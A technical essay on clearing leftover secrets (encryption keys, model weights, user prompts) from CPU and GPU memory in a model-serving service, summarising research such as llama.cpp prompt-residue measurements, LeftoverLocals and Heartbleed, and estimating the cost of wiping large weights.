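staging = torch.empty(largest, dtype=torch.uint8, pin_memory=True)
view = memoryview(staging.numpy())
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        for name, nonce, data in encrypted_tensors("weights.enc"):
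            n = len(data) - 16
            cipher.decrypt_into(nonce, data, None, view[:n])
            target = params[name]
            source = staging[:n].view(target.dtype)
            target.copy_(source.view(target.shape))
finally:
    staging.zero_()
```

`decrypt_into` writes each tensor straight into the page-locked buffer, and `copy_` sends it to the GPU. Without `non_blocking=True`, `copy_` waits for the transfer to finish, so the next tensor can safely overwrite the previous one in the buffer. The largest tensor in a model of this size is often the vocabulary table. With 128,000 entries of 8,192 numbers each, that table is 2.1 GB, just under the limit for a single AES-GCM message in python-cryptography.

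Main memory therefore never holds more than 2.1 GB of plaintext in this buffer, compared with 560 GB on the first path. The service can also wipe this plaintext with one call, because all of it is in a known location. If the service runs a separate process for each of eight GPUs, each process needs its own buffer, but the total is still under 17 GB.

The final `zero_()` matters even though the buffer is small. Without it, deleting `staging` would put up to 2.1 GB of weights into PyTorch's cache of page-locked memory, where they could stay within the process for months. The first path leaves far more data behind, but most of it goes back to the operating system once the program deletes its variables. If the programmer forgets the wipe on the second path, the leftover data is easier to read through a memory-disclosure bug.

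The wipe may not remove every copy of the plaintext. The `cryptography` package guarantees that the plaintext will end up in the caller's buffer, but the package or OpenSSL may make a temporary copy along the way. A developer could check for one by searching a memory dump for a test tensor, as with a test key.

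## Leftover data found in model servers and GPUs

Searching a memory dump for a known marker also works on a complete model server. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* with llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. They looked for users' prompts rather than keys or weights, but a prompt, like the data key in the example, reaches the server as text, and the server needs it only for a while.

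### Prompts left in llama.cpp's memory

Ibrahim and colleagues put a new identifier with 122 random bits in every prompt, so a match in memory could hardly be a coincidence. Before sending each prompt, they checked that its identifier wasn't already in the server's memory. After the response arrived, they took a snapshot of the memory and searched it for the identifier's exact text.

In two runs with four users each, every request left 13 copies of its prompt. A third run, with a single user, left 14. For a longer test, they sent requests from twelve users in turn to the same server process and took one snapshot at the end. The snapshot still contained 110 copies of prompts, from 11 of the users. If each request had left 13 copies at first, later activity had overwritten only about 46 of the 156. Because the sample was only twelve users, the 95% confidence interval for the share of exposed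 users is wide, from 64.6% to 98.5%.

The researchers followed prompts through the server with a debugger to find out where the copies came from. The JSON parser, the chat template (which puts a prompt into the format the model expects), and the code that built the internal request all made copies. C++ strings left old blocks behind as they grew. When the server freed these objects, glibc kept their memory for reuse without clearing it.

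Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from this that clearing the allocator's memory would not be enough, because the server copies the prompt at so many stages. That seems too pessimistic for copies the server has already freed, because Chow and colleagues' secure deallocation method would clear all of them.

The attacker in this study is another program running under the same user account, such as an editor plug-in. Ubuntu, the system the researchers used, normally stops such a program from reading another's memory. The counts therefore measure what an attacker would find after getting access, not how easy it is to get that access.

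Moving part of the model to a GPU didn't remove the copies, because the server still handles the text on the main processor. With a 9-billion-parameter model partly on a GPU, the researchers found nine matches in main memory after one request and 16 after two more. In a separate measurement, leaving the server idle for ten seconds made no difference. After the server exited, they found nothing in the memory regions they examined, but they note that the physical pages may still have held the data.

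Prompts can also remain on disk after the process ends. LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, wrote them to a plaintext log in the tested installation, and the researchers could still read them days later. After they turned off a setting called `logSensitiveData` and restarted the application, new prompts no longer appeared in its files. They found no prompts in the files of Ollama, a similar application.

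### What the patch missed

Ibrahim and colleagues then patched llama.cpp to wipe selected buffers that held prompts. The patch also cleared the attention cache, where the server stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. They repeated the test with twelve users:

| | Original | Patched | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose prompts were recoverable | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | None |
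| Copies | 110 | 78 | −29% |
| Recovered plaintext | 10.8 MB | 3.35 MB | −69% |

The last row gives the size of the memory regions that contained a marker, so it probably includes other data. After the patch, each exposed user still had about seven copies in memory on average, and an attacker needs only one copy.

Clearing the attention cache had little effect on speed. The researchers timed 50 requests on each of four models, with and without clearing the cache, and the mean response time changed by between −0.016 and +0.019 seconds, less than 0.6% for every model. Clearing the cache is also straightforward because the server tracks its location, and all 56 cache cells the researchers inspected had been cleared. But the prompts survived in objects that the patch didn't cover.

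The timing covers only the attention cache, though. The cache holds numbers, not text, so clearing it could not have reduced the number of text matches. The study therefore doesn't show how long it would take to wipe every copy of a prompt, although the text buffers are small and should take little time to wipe.

The cache is still worth clearing, because a model can turn it back into text. In another experiment, llama.cpp let one client restore the saved state of another client's conversation because it didn't check who owned that state. This worked in all 200 attempts, and the model repeated the other client's secret in 126 of them. Searching only for the prompt's text could miss this kind of leak.

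The main tests ran on one machine with 16 GB of memory, using models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. A collaborator repeated them on a separate server and got matching results. Other server programs handle text differently, so the figure of 13 copies applies to the tested version of llama.cpp and not to model servers in general.

### What a study of prompts says about keys and weights

The results suggest that keys could be left in memory too. If a C++ version of the example service received the data key as text inside JSON, the key would go through the same kinds of parser and growing string. There would probably be fewer copies, because the key would not go through a chat template. The patch experiment matters more than the exact number of copies, because wiping only some of them could leave a key as exposed as those prompts.

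The study is less informative about how long a key would last, because twelve requests are too few to tell. The service fetches its key once, at startup, and may then answer requests for months. That traffic could overwrite a small freed block within seconds, or never overwrite it if the program rarely allocates blocks of that size.

Hardly any of this applies to the weights. They don't pass through JSON or strings, and most are in large blocks that glibc returns to the operating system when the program frees them. The researchers also loaded ordinary model files, so there were no decryption buffers to search.

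### On-chip memory and main GPU memory

In the example, the weights end up in main GPU memory, which programmers call global memory. It holds gigabytes of data and has roughly the same role as main memory in an ordinary computer. Every part of the GPU can read it.

A GPU also has much smaller and faster memory on the chip itself. The chip consists of many compute units, each with its own processors, registers and typically 16 to 64 KB of working memory. AMD calls the working memory local memory, and NVIDIA calls it shared memory. A GPU program copies small pieces of the weights and intermediate results there while it calculates. Across a whole GPU, local memory totals between tens of kilobytes and several megabytes, according to the CERT Coordination Center.

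A leak from on-chip memory reveals data the GPU has just processed, while a leak from main GPU memory could reveal the entire model. Vendors clear the two kinds of memory in different ways, so a fix for one doesn't necessarily protect the other.

### CUDA Leaks and the AES key

Unlike ordinary operating systems, GPUs in 2013 did not reliably clear memory between processes. Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) showed this in *CUDA Leaks* on two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla C2050 for servers and a GeForce GT 640 for home computers. They used only standard features of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, and needed no special privileges.

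| Memory | What the attacker recovered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip local memory | Everything the victim's GPU program had written there | The victim's process was still running |
| Main GPU memory | All of the victim's data | The victim had exited, and the attacker allocated the same amount of memory |
| Main GPU memory, through register spills | Part of the victim's data, even while the victim was using it | GeForce only |

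When a process exited, CUDA cleared the on-chip memory but not main GPU memory. The register attack worked because GPU programs spill registers to main GPU memory, and on the GeForce that space could belong to another process.

Di Pietro and colleagues then attacked a GPU version of AES from SSLShader, a program that encrypts web traffic. They set it to encrypt the same 4 KB text repeatedly with a 128-bit key. The attacking program allocated as much GPU memory as it could and searched that memory. It found the whole plaintext or part of the key in 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla. It could recognize the key only because it had been given part of it, whereas a real attacker would have to look for data that seems unusually random. SSLShader allocated its buffers in page-locked main memory, which gave no protection because CUDA copied the data to GPU memory when that was more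 convenient.

They proposed that GPU programs should clear on-chip memory before finishing. In their test, this added 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 on the GeForce. For the timing, they overwrote the memory with a value from the input instead of zeros, because they expected the compiler to optimize the zeroing. GPU code therefore has the same dead-store problem as `load_weights`.

In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2017), Zhou, Diao and colleagues reconstructed raw data that popular applications, including Google Chrome and Adobe's PDF reader, had left in GPU memory.

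### LeftoverLocals

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that on-chip local memory still leaked between processes on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The attacker only has to run a program on the same GPU. The program, which can be shorter than ten lines, declares an array in local memory and copies whatever is already there to main GPU memory, without writing to the array first.

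On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each such call captured about 5.5 MB. While llama.cpp answered one query with a 7-billion-parameter model, the calls captured 181 MB in total. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to reconstruct the model's response:

1. The attacker captures leftover data repeatedly and compares it with known models to identify the one in use.
2. The attacker then waits for the model's last layer, which multiplies its weights by a short list of numbers computed from the conversation.
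3. That list fits in local memory, so the attacker can capture all of it.
4. The attacker multiplies it by the same weights, taken from a public copy of the model, and obtains the response.

This form of the attack needs a model that the attacker can download, so it would not work against the example service, whose weights are secret. It also did not steal a model, since Sorensen and Khlaaf considered the weights of even the last layer too large to capture in full. However, pieces of weights do pass through local memory, so a leak there could still expose parts of a secret model.

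Programmers can protect themselves by clearing local memory at the end of each GPU program. Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that the compiler may remove this step, and they suggest declaring the memory `volatile` to prevent that. Checking whether the compiler kept the step is harder on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, because programs often don't store their final GPU code in a file and few tools can analyze it. Most of the GPU code in a service like the example comes from libraries anyway.

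The vendors responded differently:

| Vendor | Findings up to February 2024 | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Vulnerable | Optional mode, available since May 2024 |
| Apple | Some devices vulnerable, including a MacBook Air with an M2 chip | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; at least one older device also appeared to be fixed |
| Qualcomm | Vulnerable | Firmware 2.07 for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs vulnerable, according to Google | Driver kit 23.3, December 2023 |
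| NVIDIA and Arm | Not vulnerable, according to the vendors | None needed |
| Intel | No leak on two tested GPUs | None announced |

Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA's GPUs may have passed their tests because earlier research had already alerted the company to such leaks. The tests covered local memory, so they don't show whether NVIDIA also fixed the leak from main GPU memory that Di Pietro and colleagues found.

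### How AMD clears GPU memory

AMD's fix for LeftoverLocals is a mode that runs the work of different processes one after another and clears the GPU's on-chip data in between. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, the mode is off by default and an administrator has to turn it on. AMD expects it to slow down machines on which several processes would otherwise use the GPU at once. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes a mode that protects against leaks from registers, with the same default and the same expected slowdown.

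On Linux, an administrator can turn on this protection for a GPU with one command:

```
echo 1 > /sys/class/drm/card0/device/enforce_isolation
```

The driver then runs a small program called a cleaner shader between processes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the shader clears local memory and the general-purpose registers. An administrator can also run it by hand, for instance when a user logs out. In May 2025, Shanmugam's patch *drm/amdgpu/gfx10* brought the cleaner shader to an older generation of AMD GPUs. According to the patch, leftover data can leak to the next program and make its results wrong.

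The cleaner shader doesn't clear main GPU memory. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, describes a separate flaw that could let a process on Linux read data another process had left there. AMD fixed this in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel and in its own May 2025 driver package. AMD doesn't say whether the driver clears memory when one process releases it or when another receives it. AMD believes that products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing, were not vulnerable. An AMD version of the example service would normally use ROCm, so the flaw probably wouldn't have exposed its weights.

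Cloud providers often divide GPUs among virtual machines, which must be kept isolated from one another. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that GPU firmware had not properly cleaned up some registers shared between virtual machines. An attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could have accessed those registers from another. The flaw affected the MI210, MI300X and MI325X data-center GPUs and a graphics card for servers. AMD had found it internally and released the fix in June 2025.

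### How NVIDIA clears GPU memory

NVIDIA's clearest commitment concerns confidential computing, the mode that restricts who can read a GPU's memory. In its operations guide for that mode, NVIDIA (2025) describes what happens when the driver shuts down:

1. The GPU and the driver share secret keys, which they agreed on when the driver started. Shutting down the driver destroys those keys.
2. The driver can't simply agree on new ones, because the GPU refuses to start another session.
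3. The operator first has to trigger a reset, which "resets and scrubs the GPU".

The next session therefore starts on a GPU that no longer holds the previous session's data. But a session can outlast the process that used the GPU. NVIDIA tells operators to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver running even when no program is using the GPU. If the example service exits with persistence mode on, the session continues and this reset doesn't happen. The weights could then remain in GPU memory inside the same virtual machine, unless the driver clears them in some other way.

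The guide does not guarantee that memory is cleared when a process allocates it or exits, whether or not confidential mode is on. In 2013, Di Pietro and colleagues complained that NVIDIA published no information on whether it zeroed freed memory. The driver may well zero it today, but operators can't confirm that from the guide.

| Event | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| A process allocates main GPU memory | No promise in the guide | Since Linux 6.10, it should not receive another process's data |
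| One process's work follows another's on the chip | Not vulnerable to LeftoverLocals | The driver clears local memory and registers if an administrator has turned this on |
| A process exits | No promise in the guide | Same protection from Linux 6.10; timing of the clearing not stated |
| Reset in confidential mode | Clears the GPU | Not covered in the bulletins |
| End of a confidential session | Reset required before the next one | Not covered in the bulletins |

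### Recent tests by outside researchers

Two groups of outside researchers independently reported AMD's flaw in main GPU memory, which makes it more likely that others could have found it too. AMD credits Levine, Sorensen and Travers, from UC Santa Cruz and Trail of Bits, and separately Rauscher and Gruss.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that read a model's weights from main GPU memory while the model was running. The attacker shared the GPU with the victim and used Rowhammer, a technique that changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. Wiping could not have protected the weights because they were still in use. From the stolen data, the researchers could tell which family of models the victim was running, even after further training.

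Neither these reports nor the llama.cpp study tested whether a current NVIDIA data-center GPU clears its main memory when a process exits. The service's developers could test this as Di Pietro and colleagues did in 2013, by filling GPU memory with a known pattern, ending the process, and having a second process allocate the same amount of memory and search it for the pattern. Finding no trace of the pattern would apply only to that GPU and driver version, so the developers would have to repeat the test after updates.

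Until they have such a result, the service should overwrite its GPU tensors before a planned shutdown. This doesn't erase older copies in PyTorch's cache of freed GPU memory, and a service that crashes can't overwrite anything. If other customers will use the machine next, the operator therefore also needs a reset that the vendor documents as clearing GPU memory.

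## Incidents in which leftover secrets were exposed

In most experiments so far, researchers gave themselves access to a program's memory. Skeptics object that an attacker with such access could read the secrets still in use, so clearing old copies does not help. Flaws in widely used software are a better test of this objection because they often expose only part of a program's memory.

### The OpenSSH roaming flaw

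People use OpenSSH to log in to remote Unix and Linux machines. The client program identifies the user with a private key, which it usually reads from a file. Version 5.4, released in 2010, added an undocumented client feature called roaming, for resuming broken connections. The security company Qualys found that a malicious server could use roaming to steal private keys, and its *Roaming through the OpenSSH client* (2016) explains how.

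The OpenSSH client kept recently sent data in a buffer so that it could resend it when resuming a broken connection. The server chose the buffer's size, and the client allocated it with `malloc`, which doesn't clear memory. If the connection broke before the client had stored anything in the buffer, a malicious server could make the client send the whole buffer, with whatever that memory had held before. The flaw, CVE-2016-0777, therefore exposed memory that the client had freed, but not the keys it was still using.

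Qualys at first thought private keys were safe, because OpenSSH wiped its key objects properly and also tried to wipe temporary copies. In experiments, however, the researchers recovered some keys partly or completely. They found three causes:

| Cause | What stayed in freed memory | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| File buffering | Part or all of the key file, in the C library's own buffer | BSD systems |
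| Reallocation | The first 1 KB of the key file (OpenSSH 6.7 and later) or 3 KB (5.9 to 6.6) | Files over 1 KB, such as a 2048-bit RSA key; before 6.7, only files over 4 KB |
| Dead-store elimination | The temporary buffer that had held the key file | GCC 5 and Clang, for every affected version except 6.6 |

Qualys considered file buffering the most serious cause. OpenSSH's developers couldn't wipe the file buffer because it belonged to the C library. On Linux, glibc happened to return such buffers to the operating system when the program closed the file, so the data left the process. That protection would end with glibc 2.23, which would use ordinary `malloc` and `free` for these buffers (Weimer, 2016, *Re*). Weimer, replying from Red Hat, did not want to reverse the change because the actual bug was elsewhere.

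The other two causes came from a rewrite of the buffer code in version 6.7. Version 6.6 cleared its temporary buffers with `explicit_bzero`, but the new code went back to calls that a compiler could delete. It also started with a buffer of 256 bytes instead of 4,096, so an ordinary key file no longer fit in the first buffer.

On OpenBSD 5.4, two connections to Qualys' test server together returned the complete text of a 2048-bit RSA key. On two Linux systems, the researchers recovered only fragments, which they suspected had additional causes.

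Several conditions limited the leak. The attacker had to control a server that the user logged in to, because someone intercepting the connection would first have had to defeat OpenSSH's authentication. The client also asked the user to press Return before it reconnected, which might have made an alert user suspicious. However, automated backups and file transfers could trigger the reconnection by themselves. From version 6.5, an unrelated bug prevented the client from reconnecting over a direct connection, which also prevented the leak.

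Keys protected by a passphrase leaked only in encrypted form. Keys that the client could use only through an authentication agent, a separate process that holds keys and signs on the client's behalf, did not leak, because the client never received them and so had no copies in its memory.

### Encrypting keys between uses

OpenSSH turned roaming off in version 7.1p2, released on the day of the advisory. By October 2016, Yang and colleagues' modified compiler found no deleted wipes in OpenSSH. But an agent can't wipe keys it still needs, and it may need them for weeks.

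For such keys, OpenSSH added a different protection in version 8.1, which OpenSSH (2019) announced in October of that year. The program now encrypts private keys in memory whenever it isn't using them. The measure targets attacks such as Meltdown and Rambleed, which infer the contents of memory that the attacker has no permission to read. It works like this:

1. OpenSSH creates 16 KB of random data, called a prekey.
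2. It derives an encryption key from the prekey and uses it to encrypt the private key.
3. When it has to sign something, it decrypts the private key, signs, and goes back to keeping the key encrypted.
4. When it no longer needs the private key, it wipes both the encrypted version and the prekey.

The wiping in the last step appears in openSUSE's *File openssh-bsc1139398-rowhammer-hardening.patch of Package openssh.31918*, which adds the feature to an older release.

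The prekey is large because these attacks misread some bits. According to OpenSSH's *branch master updated (4cd6b12c -> 1dfadb9b)* (2019), an attacker has to recover the whole prekey with high accuracy before trying to decrypt anything. Suppose an attack misreads one bit in 10,000, the errors are independent, and there is no second reading to correct them. The chance of reading all 131,072 bits correctly is then 0.9999^131,072, or about two in a million.

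This protection is much weaker against a bug that returns exact bytes, because the prekey and the encrypted key are in the same process. The attacker still needs the whole prekey, but can then decrypt any part of the encrypted key without having the rest. In the example service, the method would suit the credential for the key server, which the service may have to keep for months but rarely uses. It would not suit the GPU weights, which the service uses constantly.

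### Heartbleed and keys that have to stay

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. A client could send a server a short "heartbeat" message, which the server would send back to show the connection still worked. OpenSSL did not check the message length the client gave, so if the client overstated it, the server also returned up to 64 KB of whatever came after the message in its memory.

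A web server must keep its private key in memory because it needs the key for new connections. Some experts thought Heartbleed could not expose the key. Errata Security (2014) argued that the key could not leak because the server never freed the memory containing it, but then retracted the argument as completely wrong. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, reasoned that the key was safe because Heartbleed only read upward in memory, and the server loaded the key at startup, at a lower address than any later message.

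Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* describes the company's tests of whether Heartbleed could expose a server's private key. Cloudflare first attacked its own test server and found no trace of the key. That server had handled little traffic, so its memory had contained fewer copies to find. The company then invited the public to attack another server, and nine hours later someone published proof of having its key. According to Cloudflare, that person had sent at least 2.5 million requests, and the second person to get the key had sent about 100,000.

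An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers. Anyone who has one of them can calculate the other from the public key. For the usual 2048-bit key, each prime takes 128 bytes. Rubin Xu, another winner, explains in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys* how pieces of a prime ended up in freed memory. OpenSSL wiped its temporary numbers after use, but when a number outgrew its buffer, it freed the old buffer without clearing it. This happened every time a client connected.

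Xu collected 10,000 responses of 64 KB each and found 242 usable remnants of the primes. The remnants were incomplete because glibc overwrites the first 16 bytes of a freed block, but Xu's mathematical method needed only about 77 of a prime's 128 bytes. The complete primes that other people found came from a second, long-lived copy of each prime that OpenSSL kept to speed up its calculations.

Wiping the outgrown buffers would therefore have stopped Xu's attack but not the others. Cloudflare wrote a patch that did this and concluded it was not enough, because the second long-lived copy was particularly easy to extract. OpenSSL could have stopped making that copy, which would have slowed it somewhat, and kept the original far from message buffers. Cloudflare's more radical proposal was to keep the private key in a separate process from OpenSSL, much as an SSH agent does.

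Heartbleed also exposed passwords and cookies from earlier requests, and wiping could have protected those more effectively. The server freed each request's memory when it finished, and new messages kept reusing the same area of the heap. If the server had wiped every buffer after use, an attacker could still have read requests in progress but not completed ones.

### Whether a missing wipe gets its own CVE

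Vendors and security databases usually attribute these incidents to the flaw that exposed the data rather than to the failure to wipe it. A recent example is MongoBleed, a flaw in the MongoDB database that let a client, without logging in, claim that a compressed message was larger than it was. As Akamai's *CVE-2025-14847* explains, the server then allocated too large a buffer and returned an error message containing some of the buffer's old contents, which could include passwords and access keys.

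MongoDB found the flaw on December 12, 2025, and published it a week later, after updating its own hosted databases (MongoDB, 2025). The flaw scored 8.7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and by December 29 the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed that attackers were using it. The one-line fix corrected the message length. The same flaw would have exposed far less if MongoDB had cleared memory before freeing it, but neither the CVE nor the fix concerns wiping.

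One case involved only a missing wipe. Agarwal (2026) reported in *wolfSSL ML-DSA* that the cryptographic library wolfSSL freed a 50 KB block of memory containing a private signing key without first clearing it. The key was for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The ML-DSA standard requires programs to destroy such data as soon as they no longer need it. wolfSSL had already fixed the same mistake in three other functions.

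Agarwal showed that other code in the same process could receive the freed block, read the key and forge signatures. This worked in all 20 runs on three Linux systems and also on a Mac. The test program wiped the original key before forging a signature, so the forgery relied only on data left in the freed block. In programs with a different memory allocator or several threads, the other code might not receive the same block.

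wolfSSL fixed the code within two days but declined to request a CVE. According to Agarwal, in *Shall Destroy, Did Not*, the company called it a bug and not a vulnerability, because an attacker would need another flaw to get the data out. The developers of OpenSSL and libsodium had taken a similar view of keys left on the stack.

OpenSSH received a CVE for leftover copies alone. Before version 7.4, its server could leave private-key data in memory when a buffer grew, and an attacker who had taken over one of the server's less privileged processes might have been able to read it. Rapid7's *CVE-2016-10011* (2017) lists a score of 5.5 for an attacker who already has an ordinary user's privileges and 6.2 for one who has none.

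| Case | What the attacker needs | How others judged it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH roaming (2016) | Control of a server that the user logs in to | Medium risk, according to CERT-EU |
| OpenSSH server (CVE-2016-10011) | Access to a less privileged process on the machine | 5.5 or 6.2 |
| MongoBleed (2025) | A network connection to the database | 8.7 |
| wolfSSL (2026) | Code running in the same process | Bug, no CVE |

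The ratings seem to depend mainly on whether the leftover data crosses a security boundary. The data in wolfSSL's case stayed inside one process, while OpenSSH's reached a process that was not supposed to have it. AMD's bulletins about leftover GPU data also concerned leaks between processes or virtual machines. This is a reasonable way to prioritize fixes, but it means a count of CVEs for missing wipes leaves out most of them.

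### When a wipe changes the outcome

These cases suggest a general rule. A perfect wipe removes every leftover copy of a secret but not the copies still in use. It therefore changes the outcome of an attack only if, at the moment of the attack, the attacker can read a place that would otherwise hold a leftover copy but cannot read any copy still in use.

This can happen in two ways. The program may have finished with the secret before the attack, so L is empty. Or the flaw may expose only freed memory, so R and L don't overlap even while the secret is in use. If the wipe misses any copies, the attacker must also be unable to read them.

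| Secret and flaw | Could the attacker read a copy in use? | Would a complete wipe have protected it? |
|---|---|---|
| SSH private key, roaming | No | Yes |
| Web server's private key, Heartbleed | Yes | No |
| Password from a completed request, Heartbleed | Usually not | Yes, unless the server still kept the password elsewhere |
| ML-DSA key, hostile code in the same process | Often | Only if the program had already wiped the original |

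In the example service, the data key meets the first condition as soon as decryption ends. But if the service keeps its credential for the key server in memory and the key server still accepts it, an attacker who steals the credential can request the data key again. The operators can prevent this by letting the credential expire after startup or by accepting it only from the service's machine.

### The objection and forward secrecy

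The skeptics have a good case. Developers closed the roaming flaw, Heartbleed and MongoBleed by fixing or disabling the faulty code, and each fix protected both live and leftover secrets. Wiping protects only leftover secrets, and only if developers haven't missed a copy. Even if a program clears all its own memory, the kernel or a hypervisor may still have copies, as Weimer pointed out. If developers have time either to add wiping or to fix the flaw that lets data out, but not both, they should fix the flaw.

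Developers can fix only the flaws they know about. The roaming flaw was in the OpenSSH client for almost six years before Qualys reported it, and Heartbleed was in released versions of OpenSSL for two. During that time, wiping a secret from memory after use would have protected it even if no one knew about the flaw.

The objection also doesn't hold if the old secrets are worth more than the live ones, as they can be with forward secrecy. Under forward secrecy, two computers protect each connection with temporary keys and delete them afterwards. Someone who records the encrypted traffic and later steals the server's private key can't decrypt the recording. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that without forward secrecy, a key stolen through Heartbleed would have decrypted earlier traffic too.

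Forward secrecy depends on temporary keys being erased. If they remain in freed memory, an attacker who reads that memory can decrypt old connections that no secret still in use could decrypt. Lee and Wallach's trial attack on an Android phone worked this way.

The same attack could expose the service's data key. Suppose an attacker records the connection over which the key server sends the data key, and a month later finds that connection's session keys in the service's memory. The attacker can decrypt the recording and read the data key, even if the service has wiped every copy of it. The service therefore has to wipe the session keys as well.

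### What incident reports leave out

Reading memory seldom leaves a trace. A victim of the roaming flaw would have seen at most a message about a suspended connection. Qualys thought that sophisticated attackers might already have used the flaw but could not tell. Reports of MongoBleed confirm that attackers used it, but do not establish which secrets they obtained or whether those were leftover copies. Most of the detailed evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own machines, so it shows what an attacker could get but not how often attackers got it.

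The reports also can't show how often wiping has worked, because nobody reports an attack that returned only zeros.

Organizations that can't tell whether a key has leaked have to assume that it has. After Heartbleed, Cloudflare replaced and revoked every certificate it managed, although it had fixed its servers before the flaw became public. Its main certificate supplier's list of revoked certificates grew from about 22 KB to 4.7 MB. Cloudflare estimated that sending this list to browsers would have added about $400,000 to the supplier's monthly bandwidth bill.

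## Costs of wiping and workable methods for large weights

Wiping a 32-byte key takes about ten nanoseconds, which is too short to matter. The plaintext weights in the example are more than four billion times larger. Wiping them can take long enough to delay a startup or shutdown, but some methods avoid most of that work.

### How long it takes to wipe 140 GB

The time for a wipe is its size divided by the speed at which the hardware can write to memory. Three round numbers illustrate the range for 140 GB:

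- A loop that writes one byte per cycle on a 3 GHz processor writes 3 GB per second and needs about 47 seconds. A loop through a volatile pointer also writes one byte at a time.
- At 10 GB/s, the wipe takes 14 seconds.
- At 200 GB/s, which would take many processor cores working together, it takes 0.7 seconds.

Linux developers have measured how fast the kernel clears memory, because it has to clear pages before giving them to a program. A patch description archived by syzbot, an automated tester of kernel changes, gives a rate of 11.8 GB/s, or nearly five bytes per cycle, for clearing one 4 KB page at a time on a 2.56 GHz AMD server processor. Each page took about 323 nanoseconds, little more than three times the delay of a single memory access, so the processor had little time to start memory accesses in advance.

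Ankur Arora changed the Linux kernel to clear long stretches of memory at once (*mm*, 2026), and Linux adopted the change in February (Morton, *Merge tag 'mm-stable-2026-02-11-19-22'*, 2026). The last column of the table below applies the measured rates to the example. The benchmark counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, which makes the weights about 130 gigabytes.

| AMD processor and page size | Before the change | After the change | 140 GB after the change |
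|---|---|---|---|
| Genoa, 2 MB pages | 12.7 GB/s | 26.3 GB/s | 5.0 s |
| Genoa, 1 GB pages | 26.2 GB/s | 61.2 GB/s | 2.1 s |
| Milan, 2 MB pages | 12.9 GB/s | 17.0 GB/s | 7.7 s |
| Milan, 1 GB pages, kernel can interrupt the clearing | 17.3 GB/s | 42.2 GB/s | 3.1 s |
| Milan, 1 GB pages, kernel can't interrupt it | 17.1 GB/s | 18.0 GB/s | 7.2 s |

The last two rows differ because, when the Milan processor clears more than 32 MB in one go, it stops reserving cache space for data that nobody will read. A kernel that can't interrupt the clearing never reaches that threshold, because it has to work in batches of 8 MB to keep other tasks from waiting more than about a millisecond. Arora reports a gain of about 30% on an Intel server processor.

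These rates include the work of setting up new pages, so a program that overwrites memory it already has may be somewhat faster, or much slower if the programmer picks the wrong method. The line `view[:] = bytes(32)`, which wiped the key in the Python example, first creates 32 new zero bytes. Wiping a 140 GB buffer the same way would allocate another 140 GB just to hold the zeros. PyTorch's `zero_()` avoids this extra allocation.

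GPU memory is far faster. At the nominal 3.35 TB/s of NVIDIA's H100, wiping 80 GB would take about 24 milliseconds. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) lists nominal rates of up to 8 TB/s for the next generation, the B200, and 22 TB/s for the one after, Rubin. Programs get less than the nominal rate:

| GPU | Rate | Test | 80 GB at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2.96 TB/s | Copying 1 GiB | 27 ms |
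| GB200 | 3.96 TB/s | Combining two arrays into a third | 20 ms |
| B200 | 6.54 TB/s | Peak bandwidth measured for a benchmark | 12 ms |

The GB200 figures come from *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026) and the B200 figure from *TileBench* (2026). None of these tests measured writing alone, which is all a wipe does, so the times are estimates. Even if a wipe takes ten times as long as estimated, a service still has time to overwrite its GPU tensors at every planned shutdown.

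### Unneeded copies cost time too

The kernel clears every new page a program uses, so each extra copy of the weights adds time even if the program never wipes it. The straightforward Python program described earlier writes four copies, or 560 GB. If all of them go into new pages, the kernel spends about 41 seconds clearing memory at the older Genoa rate for 2 MB pages. For the version with one 2.1 GB buffer, clearing takes less than 0.2 seconds.

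*UMLoad* (2026), a system for loading models on machines whose processor and GPU share memory, has the GPU zero memory during allocation, because zeroing by the processor accounts for much of the time those machines spend allocating it. UMLoad splits a large request into batches, and the processor prepares the next batch while the GPU clears the current one. The processor still has to flush its caches for the whole range, because old data in a cache could otherwise later overwrite the GPU's zeros.

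Wiping the 420 GB that the straightforward program leaves in main memory would take another 42 seconds at 10 GB/s, while wiping the single buffer would take 0.2 seconds. Programmers should therefore write much the same loader whether they want a fast startup or few leftover copies.

### Clearing everything that programs free

An operator can also use secure deallocation for the whole system. In 2005, Chow and colleagues timed it on a Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory. Their C library zeroed heap blocks in `free`, and their kernel cleared released pages within about five seconds.

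Linux has had a similar option, `init_on_free`, since 2019, which makes the kernel zero pages and its own heap objects as soon as they are freed. In *mm*, Potapenko, who added the option, measured its overhead. The table also includes a kernel test robot's result for the photo editor darktable.

| What the system clears | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Heap blocks, in `free` (Chow and colleagues) | SPEC CPU2000 programs and Firefox 1.0 | Under 7% |
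| Unused stack, every five seconds (Chow and colleagues) | The same | Under 2% |
| Stack, at every function return (Chow and colleagues) | The same | Mostly 10% to 40% |
| Released pages, within five seconds (Chow and colleagues) | Compiling the Linux kernel | About 1% |
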